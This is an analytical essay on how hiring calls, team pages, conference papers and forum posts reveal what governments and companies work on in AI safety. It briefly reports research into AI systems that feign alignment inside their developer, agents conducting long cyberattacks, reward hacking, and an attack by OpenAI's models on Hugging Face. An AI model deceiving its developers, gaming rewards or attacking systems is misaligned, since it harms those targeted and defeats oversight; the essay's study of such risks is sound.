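The EU AI Office enforces the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, and can fine companies that break it. In July 2026 it invited people to express interest in four kinds of job: technology specialist, legal officer, operations specialist and paralegal. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimates about 40 such posts in 2027. The posts are legally classed as "contract staff for auxiliary tasks", although some of the people hired would investigate possible breaches of the Act.

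The call names four of the five threat models among the specialisms it seeks in technology experts: "loss of control, CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation" (CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). The fifth, harm to users, appears only indirectly, in a broader reference to public health and safety. The EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models includes the same four risks, so the list probably reflects what the office has to supervise more than a fresh judgement about which dangers matter most.

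The Commission could hire very few specialists in each danger. The call doesn't divide the 40 posts among the four kinds of job, and experts in particular risks are one of the ten sorts of technology specialist it lists. If the Commission divided the posts evenly at both levels, it would hire ten technology specialists, including one risk expert for all four dangers. The real division will differ, and the call also covers AI safety and security specialists, whose work would overlap with the risk experts' work. Still, the 40 posts are for enforcing the Act, and not all of them are for preventing loss of control. The call mainly serves two units, one for regulation and compliance and the other for AI safety, and gives no number of posts for either.

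The European Commission also attaches unusually explicit conditions. Recruitment depends on the EU's 2027 budget and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the EU had agreed neither when the call appeared. The second budget matters because the first contracts last a year, so the salary of someone who starts in June 2027 will run into 2028. The Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop recruitment. It will keep applicants' details in a database and search it whenever a vacancy arises, but passing the tests does not guarantee a job.

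The EU's call discloses that the money for its 40 planned hires hasn't been agreed, which a company would have no obligation to do. This candour makes the call look weaker than a company's advert that may be just as uncertain. An analyst should record the 40 as an estimate made in July 2026, and wait for the 2027 budget and then for appointments before recording a commitment. The threat models are already usable evidence, because officials chose to ask for that expertise whether or not the money arrives.

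### Three British calls in about a year

In July 2025 the UK institute began recruiting people to work on criminals' use of AI. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* describes adverts for a lead on criminal misuse and an engineer to test how AI agents could help criminals. The institute planned to model the risks, do technical research and develop interventions, but hadn't decided what the interventions would be. The adverts are therefore evidence of a commitment to study the problem before the government had a policy for solving it.

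The early-2026 advert was for a planned team on risks from AI agents, and it describes projects far more specific than the phrase "loss of control". One would model an AI system that only appears to share its developers' aims while it works inside the company that built it. Another would model an AI agent carrying out a long cyberattack. For each scenario, the researchers would work out which steps have to happen, how plausible they are and which tests would be most informative. They would then pass those tests to the institute's other teams and look for countermeasures the UK government could put in place.

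This detail helps with classification, since the second scenario belongs under both cyberattack and loss of control, but it doesn't help with counting, because the AI Security Institute used this one advert to recruit at every level from junior to principal researcher.

The August 2026 advert was for a programme manager in an existing team that tests models' abilities in hacking, working autonomously and doing AI research. Although the job is not a research post, it is reasonable evidence that the team's research is growing. The AI Security Institute expected the team to deliver more complex programmes over the following twelve months, and a team usually needs such a manager only once it has grown too busy to organise itself.

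The institute published many other adverts during those months, including the call for chemical and biological specialists, so these three calls are not enough to conclude that its focus shifted. Taken alone, they seem to suggest a move from criminals who use AI towards AI systems that act on their own.

### Six American teams and no vacancies

The US centre, now abbreviated CAISSI, describes six teams on its careers page: Agent Security, Applied Systems, Chem/Bio, Cyber, Frontier Assessment and Partnerships. Under each description, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* states that the team "is not hiring at this time". The page is still good evidence of how the centre divides its work, even though a count of vacancies would be zero for every threat model.

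| Threat model | EU call, July 2026 | UK adverts, 2025–26 | US careers page, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological | Chemical and biological |
| Cyberattack | Named | Criminal misuse, tests of hacking ability | A team of its own |
| Loss of control | Named | A planned team | Not named |
| Manipulation | Named | Partly, through online fraud | Not named |
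| Harm to users | Only as public health and safety | Not named | Not named |

The US centre's closest work to loss of control is its Agent Security team's study of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the task as intended. The centre may go no further because its mandate, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are missing from that list, perhaps because the Department of Energy, with which the centre coordinates, already has the experts. Since another agency may cover a risk, its absence from one agency's adverts is weak evidence about the whole government's priorities.

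The teams were recruiting earlier in the year. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) appeared on 3 February, the day NIST created the careers page, and closed on 23 February. The job paid $121,785 to $197,200. The person hired would evaluate American and foreign AI systems, follow the technology's progress and spread, and work with other teams on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The September description of the same team is similar, but adds work with companies on testing models before release and leaves out the spread of AI and its economic importance. These differences may reflect a change of emphasis, or only that one text advertises a single job and the other summarises a team.

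It is not possible to tell whether the centre filled the February posts, froze them or paused recruitment. NIST gives no reason on the careers page. The posts may have been filled, since the closing dates had passed months before. NIST had also said that it might make more than one appointment from the Frontier Assessment advert. Applicants could see in their accounts on USAJOBS, the federal recruitment site, when the agency had made a decision, but the public could not.

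Other evidence suggests disruption but doesn't prove a hiring freeze. The centre's director was hired and fired within days in April 2026, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November the centre had lost other staff, had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent head. A pause in hiring would make sense because new managers often want to choose their own staff, but an agency with little money might also stop hiring once it had filled its posts.

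The centre's budget of $10 million a year would pay about 50 people at the top of the February pay range, with nothing left for computing power, offices or pensions. Filling Anthropic's 32 openings for people to stop misuse would cost nearly $10 million a year. ABC News puts the US budget at about an eighth of the British institute's. That ratio is more useful for comparing the two governments' commitments than the fact that one had open posts in August and the other had none in September.

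New people can join a group even when it is "not hiring". Applied Systems was still taking part in a research fellowship scheme with application rounds in February and August. In December 2025 the centre had mentioned guest researchers and collaborations with nonprofits as other ways to get involved. If the three officials move to the White House, the centre's headcount will fall even if they keep doing the same work.

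### Did the duties change with the names?

NIST updated the US centre's careers page on 30 September 2026, but the centre could have stopped hiring months earlier, because the update may only have changed the page's vocabulary. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that President Trump had ordered departments that month to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", or "SI". The careers page now asks for people with a passion for Super Intelligence.

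To most researchers, superintelligence means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities, and AAAI used the word in that sense in its call for alignment papers. A keyword search would therefore appear to show a surge of federal interest in the most speculative part of AI safety, and might even date it to the wrong decade. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is a general page about the agency's AI work. NIST changed it on the same day as the careers page, but it still carries its original publication date of June 2017. A search for "AI" alone would wrongly suggest that some agencies had stopped working on the subject.

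Comparing the centre's duties before and after the new vocabulary can test whether it affected the centre's work. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, from December 2025, listed example projects under the centre's previous name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Work | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Testing whether AI can predict and design biological molecules | The same |
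| Cyber | Testing whether AI can find and exploit software weaknesses | The same, with the word "offensive" added |
| Security of AI systems | Malicious instructions, jailbreaks, hidden backdoors | Hijacked agents, poisoned data, jailbreaks, reward hacking |
| Political bias in foreign models | Listed | Not listed |

The duties on weapons and cyberattack hardly changed. The list for the security of AI systems did change, but not because of the renaming, since an earlier advert for the Agent Security team, in which NIST still used the old name, already included hijacking, poisoned data, jailbreaking and "specification gaming", which is close to reward hacking. The omission of political bias could be a real change, though the December list gave only examples, and the centre's mandate still covers foreign influence through rivals' AI systems. On this evidence, the September renaming mainly changed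 the wording and had little effect on the work.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already dropped "safety" from the centre's name in June 2025, when he announced that he would reform the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FedScoop, a US government technology news site, saw the new name as a shift from safety to rapid development, but found that the body's main role looked largely the same. The mandate NIST (2025) announced that month, to be industry's main contact for testing and research on commercial AI, still stands, with "SI" in place of "AI". Comparing adverts from before and after June 2025 would be a stronger test, since the jobs can change while the mandate stays the same.

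The UK's renaming came with a larger change in the work. The institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and was renamed the AI Security Institute in early 2025. UKTN reports that it dropped its focus on bias, copyright and freedom of speech at the same time, which the fact-checking organisation Full Fact criticised. The cybercrime adverts followed within months, so the new name was an early sign of some of the hiring.

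The word "security" was a poor guide to the UK institute's work on loss of control. In July 2025 the UK government launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, and in early 2026 the institute advertised jobs for its team working on risks from agents. A researcher who took "security" to mean protection from hackers would have concluded that the institute was retreating from work on loss of control, when it was adding money and jobs for that work over the same twelve months.

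British officials may have found alignment easier to defend as a security problem than as a safety problem, while American officials may have kept their programme by accepting each new name. Either would be an example of what Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, in which the label satisfies political leaders while staff continue the same work. The adverts can't confirm the motive, but they show that an institute's name is a poor guide to its work.

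### Researchers who leave and take the subject with them

In June 2026 several members of the UK institute's alignment team left to start a nonprofit with Timaeus, a small research organisation that works on the theory of alignment. Clark (2026) reported the launch in *Import AI 461* under the nonprofit's original name, Sequent, which has since changed to Resolution. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, and his colleagues Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau. They wanted 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

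Resolution wants principled reasons to expect that a system which behaves well in tests will also behave well on large tasks that people can't easily supervise. It is pursuing several theoretical approaches at once, because its founders think each will probably fail, and it plans to use AI to automate much of the research. The founders first hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million. According to *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, they got $160 million from a single philanthropic funder. That is 16 times the US centre's annual budget.

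These researchers stayed in the field, which also gained money, but the British government lost some of its experts. Suppose five people leave a government team of ten and their new nonprofit hires ten more from other fields. The number of people working on alignment doubles to twenty, but the number in government halves to five. Seeing both changes requires counting the institute's staff as well as the whole field.

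The departures were not necessarily a judgement on the institute. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving explained that he was moving back to California for his family, called the institute his favourite job so far and encouraged experienced researchers to apply for his old position. He was also staying on as an adviser, so he had a reason to be polite. But his account is consistent with the founders' published case for independence, in which they compare a nonprofit with an AI company, not with a government. They expected to be freer to raise the alarm from outside a company, and they thought the companies' safety research had narrowed to too few approaches.

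The move could still change the work. The institute had promised recruits early access to frontier models and colleagues across the national security agencies. Resolution expects companies may refuse to share their most advanced models with independent researchers who haven't invested heavily in security. Resolution has more freedom to choose its theories but will find it harder to turn results into government policy, an ability Irving considered one of the institute's main strengths.

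It is unclear whether the institute has replaced the people who left. The AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* listed no open technical posts in late November 2026, though the institute was still looking for an engineer to run its office technology. It may have hired replacements over the summer, moved staff from other teams or decided to support alignment mainly through grants. The £30 million Alignment Project, which the departing researchers' team had run, pays people outside the institute, so it would not appear in a headcount or a list of vacancies. The names on the institute's alignment papers in 2027 should show how much of the team remains.

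## What do these indicators catch that papers and posts miss?

Job adverts and team descriptions show that companies and governments want people who can test whether AI models would help someone make biological weapons, but the best recent count of AI safety papers contains almost nothing on the subject. The names on a government institute's papers can show which alignment researchers still work there, because alignment researchers normally publish, but checking those names would miss many of the people who do biological weapons testing.

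### What 55,794 conference papers show

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers every paper accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper by its title and abstract as AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers (4.2%) as AI safety. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (9 of 2,701 papers) to 1.5% in 2023 and 8.3% in 2026 (999 of 11,979).

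The model's mistakes are unlikely to explain that growth. It labelled only nine papers from 2019 as safety, so it wrongly included at most 0.3% of that year's papers. The same error rate in 2026 would account for about 40 of the 999. But its error rate may have risen, because far more papers now concern language models and use safety terms without being about safety.

The model then gave each safety paper one of 17 subjects.

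| Subject | Meaning | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Working out what happens inside a model | 657 |
| Alignment training | Training models to behave as people intend | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Resisting inputs that someone designed to cause errors | 298 |
| Red-teaming | Attacking models to find their weaknesses | 286 |
| Safeguards | Blocking harmful requests and answers | 199 |
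| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI on work that people can't easily check | 164 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Testing whether models can do harmful things | 55 |
| Monitoring | Watching models for signs of bad behaviour | 53 |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks from AI systems interacting | 45 |
| Scheming and deception | Models that mislead people about their aims | 34 |
| Agent foundations | Theory of how goal-directed systems reason | 27 |
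| Policy and governance | Rules for AI and the companies that build it | 26 |
| Control | Preventing harm from a model that may be trying to cause it | 9 |
| Strategy and forecasting | How AI may develop and what to do about it | 8 |
| Model organisms | Models that researchers deliberately make misbehave | 5 |
| Biological risk | AI's contribution to biological threats | 3 |
| AI welfare | Whether AI systems have interests that matter morally | 2 |

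The dataset leaves out rejected papers, workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which its creators say make up a large part of safety work. In 2019, the Safe ML workshop alone accepted 35 papers, almost four times the number of safety papers in the main programmes of all three conferences. Many of the 35 were about adversarial examples, and the model might have put some of those papers in another class. The creators also warn that the boundary between safety and the neighbouring classes is unclear. They scored how central safety was to each paper but not how relevant the paper was to existential risk, because language models rated that relevance poorly and even people sometimes disagreed about it.

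Other counts give very different totals. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started from about 350 papers, followed citations to find more, and ended up with almost 4,000. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, from a project that tracks research worldwide, used a much broader definition and found about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, about 2% of all AI research. The previous edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, also gave 2% for 2017 to 2022, counting work on fairness, explainable models and gender bias as safety research. So safety's share grew fivefold between 2019 and 2023 on the narrow definition at three conferences, but seems to have barely changed on the broad definition across all AI research.

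### The same threat models in papers, posts and jobs

In the conference dataset, 28% of safety papers are on interpretability and 0.1% are on biological risk. On LessWrong, a forum where people have discussed AI risk for more than a decade, 1,493 posts are tagged interpretability and 88 are tagged biosecurity. The table shows the closest categories from both sources alongside the recruitment and teams of companies and AI institutes.

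| Threat model | Conference papers | Posts on LessWrong, by tag | Jobs and teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 3 on biological risk | 88 on biosecurity | Anthropic's misuse openings; the British, American and EU institutes |
| Cyberattack | No category | 11 on cybersecurity | Anthropic's misuse openings; all three institutes |
| Loss of control | 9 on control, 34 on scheming and deception | 771 on AI control | OpenAI; the British and EU institutes |
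| Manipulation | No category | 34 on AI persuasion | Anthropic's openings on scams; the EU call |
| Harm to users | No category | 19 on psychosis linked to chatbots | OpenAI's teams for vulnerable users |

These figures are not directly comparable, because a forum post can have several tags while each conference paper has one subject, and some biosecurity posts have nothing to do with AI. Most of the 17 subjects also describe methods, so a paper that tests whether a model can help make a virus more dangerous could count as a dangerous-capability evaluation, and one on making models refuse to help could count as safeguards. Three is therefore a minimum for biology. But even if all 55 dangerous-capability papers were about biological weapons, the total would be 58, or 2.5% of safety papers.

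*From Paperclips to Bombs* is the nearest thing to a study of forum posts by threat model. It analysed 884 posts about AI risk and alignment from the year before and the year after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. From reading a sample, it identified two ways of discussing risk. "Abstract" posts were about future dangers from AI's own actions, such as a superintelligence that pursues the wrong goal, and "tangible" posts were about people misusing current systems. It then used a program to compare each post with 32 typical sentences written for each kind and measure which set the post resembled more. The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% before the release to 39.5% after it.

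The authors think this figure probably overstates the change, since many posts mix the two kinds of risk. Their program agreed with the consensus of three human readers on 85% of 40 test posts. The bigger problem for a comparison with job adverts is that the study counts both malware and bombs as tangible, so its categories don't separate cyberattacks from weapons. Brooks sorted all posts from 2024 and 2025 on another forum, the Effective Altruism Forum, into up to 60 clusters, but by topic rather than by threat model.

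No published study appears to allow a like-for-like comparison of posts, papers and jobs by threat model. Such a comparison would require sorting all three, from the same year, by the same written rules. Even then the units would differ. If six people who test models for biological risk publish nothing, and six interpretability researchers publish four papers a year, interpretability makes up 100% of the work when measured by papers and half when measured by staff.

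### Why biological work yields so few papers

Some results are too dangerous to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), guidelines from an industry body for frontier companies, recommends publishing high-level findings from biological tests unless they would confirm a specific new biological threat or an exploitable weakness. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that detailed test transcripts can themselves contain hazardous information, and suggests that companies remove the sensitive parts. A biological test with the questions and answers removed may still inform a regulator, but conference reviewers would have trouble judging it.

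Companies do publish some of these results in the reports that accompany new models. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, states that most frontier companies now run their own private biosecurity evaluations. It cites Google DeepMind reports which found that Gemini 3 Pro reached an alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but stayed below the critical level. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes private tests on tasks that correspond directly to harmful biological agents or to stand-ins for them. Meta's model did no better than similar open models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three such reports from spring 2025 against a reporting standard. A count of conference papers includes this work only if someone also submits it to a conference.

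Much of the work would not make a paper even if publishing it were harmless. Conference papers are expected to report something new, but repeating last year's biological test on this year's model is useful mainly because the test is the same. An analyst who reviews flagged accounts makes decisions about users, and an engineer who improves a filter by 2% may never write it up. *On closed-door AI safety research*, whose author asked current and former employees of frontier companies about publication, concludes that most unpublished safety work probably stays unpublished because publishing takes time and effort, or because nobody considers a small improvement worth a paper. The author is much less sure about the more worrying reasons, such as keeping a safety technique from competitors or avoiding bad publicity.

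The accounts from OpenAI in that essay seem to conflict. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in 2025 that many people there worked on practical risks, including biological weapons and self-harm, and that "most of the work which is done isn't published". Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had published most of its research relevant to existential risk. Both could be right if OpenAI publishes its research on loss of control and keeps its work against misuse private. Its papers would then make it look more concerned with loss of control, relative to misuse, than its staffing does. However, Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance when publishing work that drew attention to existential risk, and Gao admitted that he may be unusually good at ignoring such pressure.

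Biological work also appears in places that a dataset of machine-learning conferences doesn't cover. On 26 October 2026, UK AISI published two blog posts in its chemical and biological category. In one, researchers tested whether removing dangerous material from the training data of protein models is an effective safeguard, and found that it is, but that it may not survive further training. In the other, they tested whether AI coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from a published description. Both studies would suit a machine-learning conference, so later versions may appear at one. A study of whether AI helps novices in a laboratory would fit better in a biology or security journal, where the reviewers know how to judge laboratory work.

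Hiring also comes before results. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute began testing frontier models in November 2023, and its first public analysis of the trends drew on two years of tests. In the meantime, its job adverts could show what it planned to test. ByteDance's new safety team is at an earlier stage, with ten posts to fill and a mandate that includes biological weapons. Reviews of the field also have trouble capturing work at this stage. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* tried to include early projects but admits that it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that could already become a paper.

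Commercial secrecy affects all subjects, though not equally. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers, and tougher internal review that made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in its products. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing. An embargo can distort publication trends even if every paper is eventually published. If a team finishes ten papers a month and has to hold each for six months, it publishes 60 in the first year instead of 120, despite doing the same amount of research. In the second year it publishes 120 again, so its output appears to double.

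The danger of publishing probably explains less of the gap than it first seems to. The institute's posts, *BioTIER* and the companies' model reports show that people can publish a lot about biological risk without revealing much sensitive detail. The dataset's categories, the routine nature of much of the work and the use of other outlets could be enough to produce a very low count. Danger better explains why the published results lack detail. An outsider may learn that a model passed a biological test without learning what questions were on it.

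### When posts and papers come first

AI welfare shows the opposite pattern, with many posts but few papers or jobs. LessWrong lists 153 posts on AI rights or welfare and 131 on AI sentience, though some posts may have both tags. None of the five threat models covers the subject, because the possible victim is the AI system. Few organisations employ anyone to work on it, so an index of job adverts would include almost none on AI welfare, and the conference dataset has only two papers. Anyone can write a philosophical argument about AI welfare without a laboratory, a budget or access to a frontier model. The same is true of speculative dangers such as "s-risks", futures with suffering on an astronomical scale. S-risks have 94 posts on the forum but no category among the 17 subjects.

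A few enthusiasts can write many posts, so 153 posts do not prove that AI researchers in general care about the welfare of AI systems. But posts may be the only place where an outsider can notice a subject like this before an institution funds work on it.

Research on AI control gives firmer evidence that people outside companies can write about a subject before the companies do. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and found none on control, although universities and nonprofits were already exploring it. Someone reading only the companies' papers in mid-2024 would have missed the subject. The forum now has 771 posts on AI control, about half as many as on interpretability, whereas the conferences have accepted 9 papers on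 control and 657 on interpretability.

Papers also capture safety work by people whom safety employers don't hire. A full-text search of the safety papers in the conference dataset found links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders in 5 of 9 papers from 2019 and 150 of 954 (16%) from 2026. The search is estimated to miss about 10% of affiliations. Even so, most of the growth in safety papers came from researchers outside the dedicated safety field, many of whom presumably hold ordinary university posts. If a computer science professor switches from image recognition to safeguards, the change doesn't show up in safety job adverts or company announcements of new teams.

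### How much of the companies' published research is about safety?

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tried to measure this directly for three companies. Its author collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, used a language model to estimate from each title how likely it was to be about safety, and fitted a trend for each company. Safety's share of output fell clearly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. The author concluded that Anthropic's reputation for safety mostly dates from around 2023, and that people judging only by current output might rank it equal with OpenAI.

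That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* says its biggest fault is giving every item the same weight, although a blog post and a paper mean different things at different companies. Weighting items by their number of authors, as it suggests, would help. Anthropic may also have done as much safety research as before while publishing more about its products, which would lower safety's share. Readers pointed out that the study had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, and that DeepMind's many scientific papers lower its safety share but aren't evidence about its work on language models.

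One reader objected that the important figure is safety's share of work on frontier language models, and companies publish little of that work. Suppose a company has 10 safety researchers who publish 10 papers a year and 90 others who make its models more capable and also publish 10. Safety makes up half of its papers but only a tenth of its researchers. Secret work on capabilities makes publications overstate safety's share of the work, while secret work on misuse makes them understate it. Outsiders don't know which effect is larger at a given company.

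A bigger sample doesn't remove this problem. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities, and 1,178 of them were about safety or reliability. With credit for joint papers divided, safety made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The study also found signs that publication of AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind.

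The companies' papers largely ignored manipulation and harm to users. A keyword search found 8 company papers on misinformation and related abuse, compared with 53 from universities. It found 22 papers on persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour, 6 from companies and 16 from universities, and none of them covered addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since research on such harms could hurt sales or help people who sue. That is plausible, but their data exclude the safety reports that accompany new models, and a company could employ fifty people to catch scammers without publishing anything about scams. The papers are good evidence of what companies teach other researchers about these harms, but not of how many staff they assign to them.

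Delaney and colleagues tried to adjust for unpublished work by considering companies' incentives. Of the 80 papers in their sample, 39% were about improving human feedback, which makes chatbots more useful as well as safer, and 24% were about interpretability. They noted that publishing interpretability research causes relatively few problems, while publishing some research on attacks could teach people how to get past a company's defences. Interpretability therefore makes up a large share of papers, both in their sample and at the conferences, partly because it is easy to publish.

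### Where each kind of work shows up

The ratings below are rough judgements of how often an outsider could find each kind of work in each place.

| Kind of work | Conference papers | Forum posts | Workshops | Job adverts and teams | Company and institute reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Often | Often | Often | Often | Sometimes |
| Tests for help with biological weapons | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely | Often | Often, without the hazardous details |
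| Daily enforcement against misuse | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Often | Sometimes |
| Research that an institution has planned but not begun | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely | Often | Sometimes |
| AI welfare and speculative risks | Rarely | Often | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Safety research by university staff outside the field's own organisations | Often | Sometimes | Often | Rarely | Rarely |

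## How long do institutions take to act on what is being discussed?

Job adverts can appear long before the resulting papers, but they may still come years after outsiders began to worry about a danger. By 12 May 2026 OpenAI was recruiting for *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Preparedness*, a job that involves preparing for AI systems that build better AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good had written about that possibility in 1965. Time magazine covered it at length in August 2026 in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, where Booth (2026) asked whether the public should believe the fears of the people building AI. The lag is 61 years if measured from Good's work, but the advert appeared three months before the Time article.

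### How to measure the wait

Lag is the time between a risk becoming widely discussed and an institution committing resources to it, so both events need a date. Wide discussion could reasonably be dated to the first month in which three general news outlets each publish an article mainly about the risk. Requiring three outlets prevents one journalist's enthusiasm from determining the date. Articles about the commitment itself shouldn't count. OECD's *OpenAI Offers High-Paying Role to Address Future AI Self-Improvement Risks* (2026) records press coverage of OpenAI's advert on 24 May, but journalists wrote those articles because OpenAI had already acted.

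A rise in the number of research papers on self-improving AI needn't mean that anyone is worried, because the subject is broad. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, on subjects ranging from systems that revise their own answers to systems that conduct AI research.

The analyst also has to choose which date counts as the commitment. For a workshop it could be the day the chairs accept it or the day it meets, which are five months apart at NeurIPS in 2026. For a job it could be the day the advert appears or the new employee's first day. Either choice works if the analyst applies it to every risk and institution.

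Some commitments haven't been made yet. Suppose five risks became widely discussed at different times, and an institution formed teams for three of them after 6, 12 and 30 months. The other two still have no team after 18 and 36 months. Counting these unfinished waits as zero gives an average of 9.6 months, and leaving them out gives 16. Both figures are too low, since one unfinished wait is already longer than any finished one.

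Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and they often solve it with the Kaplan–Meier method. After 6 months, one of the five risks gets a team and 80% are still waiting. After 12 months, one of the remaining four gets a team, which leaves 60%. The risk that has waited 18 months then drops out of the calculation, because nobody knows how much longer it will wait, and two risks remain. One of them gets a team at 30 months, which halves the share still waiting to 30%, so the median wait is 30 months, when the share first falls below half. Five risks are too few for a reliable estimate, but the example shows how badly a simple average can mislead when many of the risks are new.

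An analyst may also know that a team exists without knowing when it began. If the first sign of the team appeared 20 months after the risk became widely discussed, the lag was at most 20 months. If an institution has still not acted after 20 months, its lag will be at least 20 months. A table that leaves the lag blank in both cases loses this information.

### Delays fixed by the calendar

Workshop proposers for NeurIPS 2026 could apply from late April until 6 June, according to Zamzmi and colleagues. The chairs told them the results on 11 July, the list of accepted workshops was public by August, and the workshops meet between 11 and 13 December. The first workshops therefore meet 188 days after the deadline. If NeurIPS keeps the same calendar in 2027, a risk that became widely discussed the day after the 2026 deadline could not have its own workshop until December 2027, 18 months later.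 For risks that emerge evenly through the year, the average wait would be about a year, even if somebody always proposed a workshop and the chairs always accepted it.

OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, about six weeks after the deadline for NeurIPS workshop proposals. The earliest NeurIPS workshop in response would therefore be in December 2027, so the lack of one in 2026 is not evidence about the conference's priorities. Researchers could respond sooner by submitting papers to the accepted workshops, which had a suggested deadline of 29 August, or by applying to hold a social by 5 September. A paper about the attack could appear at the *Agents in the Wild* workshop within five months of the disclosure, but not in the main programme, which had a deadline of 6 May.

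Companies have no such fixed calendar for hiring. OpenAI found its latest head of preparedness within about two months of advertising the job. The European Commission took expressions of interest for its planned enforcement posts until 8 September 2026 and expects to fill them during 2027. A successful applicant would therefore start roughly four to sixteen months after the deadline, and must also register in a separate EU recruitment database and may face tests and an interview.

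A public budget can add a delay before recruitment begins. If an agency discovers in February that it needs ten biologists, it may have to request them in the following year's budget, and the money for their salaries would arrive at least ten months later. Recruitment would take another four to sixteen months, for a total of 14 to 26 months. The Commission reduced this delay by inviting applications before the EU had agreed the funding.

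### Three dated chains

*Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of July 2014, brought the problem of aligning superhuman systems to a wide audience, so it is a reasonable point to start counting from. The NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop, whose organisers emphasised existential risks, followed in December 2022. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and recruited for it at the same time. The UK institute had an alignment team by July 2025, when the government launched the Alignment Project.

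Measuring by named teams makes companies look slower to act than they were. In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a joint paper on training AI systems from people's judgements of how the systems behave, partly as a contribution to alignment. Counting that paper as a commitment would cut the companies' lag from nine years to three.

For biological weapons, one starting point is June 2023, when Emily Soice, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues described an exercise at MIT in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots about causing a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had suggested four possible pathogens. OpenAI announced its Preparedness team, which covered biological threats among others, in October 2023. The UK institute published results from chemical and biological tests in May 2024, so it must have had staff working on this by then. It was still hiring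 in mid-2026, when Built In London's *AI Security Institute* listed a job leading its chemical and biological research programme.

The first advert for such work is harder to date, because employers take old adverts down. No 2026 workshop title at NeurIPS or ICML mentions weapons, but a complete search would also have to cover earlier years and biosecurity conferences.

Workshops on AI that improves AI came before the job adverts but had a different purpose. In April 2025, *Self-Improving Foundation Models Without Human Supervision* (Setlur, Kang and colleagues) brought researchers together to discuss how models could train on data that models generate, because high-quality text from the internet is running short. ICLR hosted another workshop in 2026 on how to build "powerful and reliable self-improving AI systems". Its topics included how to govern such systems, but most were methods for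 making them work, so the workshop was not a first response to the danger. Kirsch (2026) gave *Invited Talk 1* there on 26 April, about two weeks before OpenAI's advert was online.

| Step | Alignment of superhuman systems | Help with biological weapons | AI that improves AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First influential text | July 2014 | June 2023 | 1965 |
| Workshop on the danger | December 2022 (8 years 5 months) | None at NeurIPS or ICML in 2026 | None at NeurIPS or ICML in 2026 |
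| Dedicated advert | July 2023 (9 years) | Before July 2026, exact date unknown | By May 2026 (61 years) |
| Company team | July 2023 (9 years) | October 2023 (4 months) | No separate team, but a named research lead by August 2026 |
| Institute team | By July 2025 (at most 11 years) | By May 2024 (at most 11 months) | No separate team, but part of a British team's work by August 2026 |

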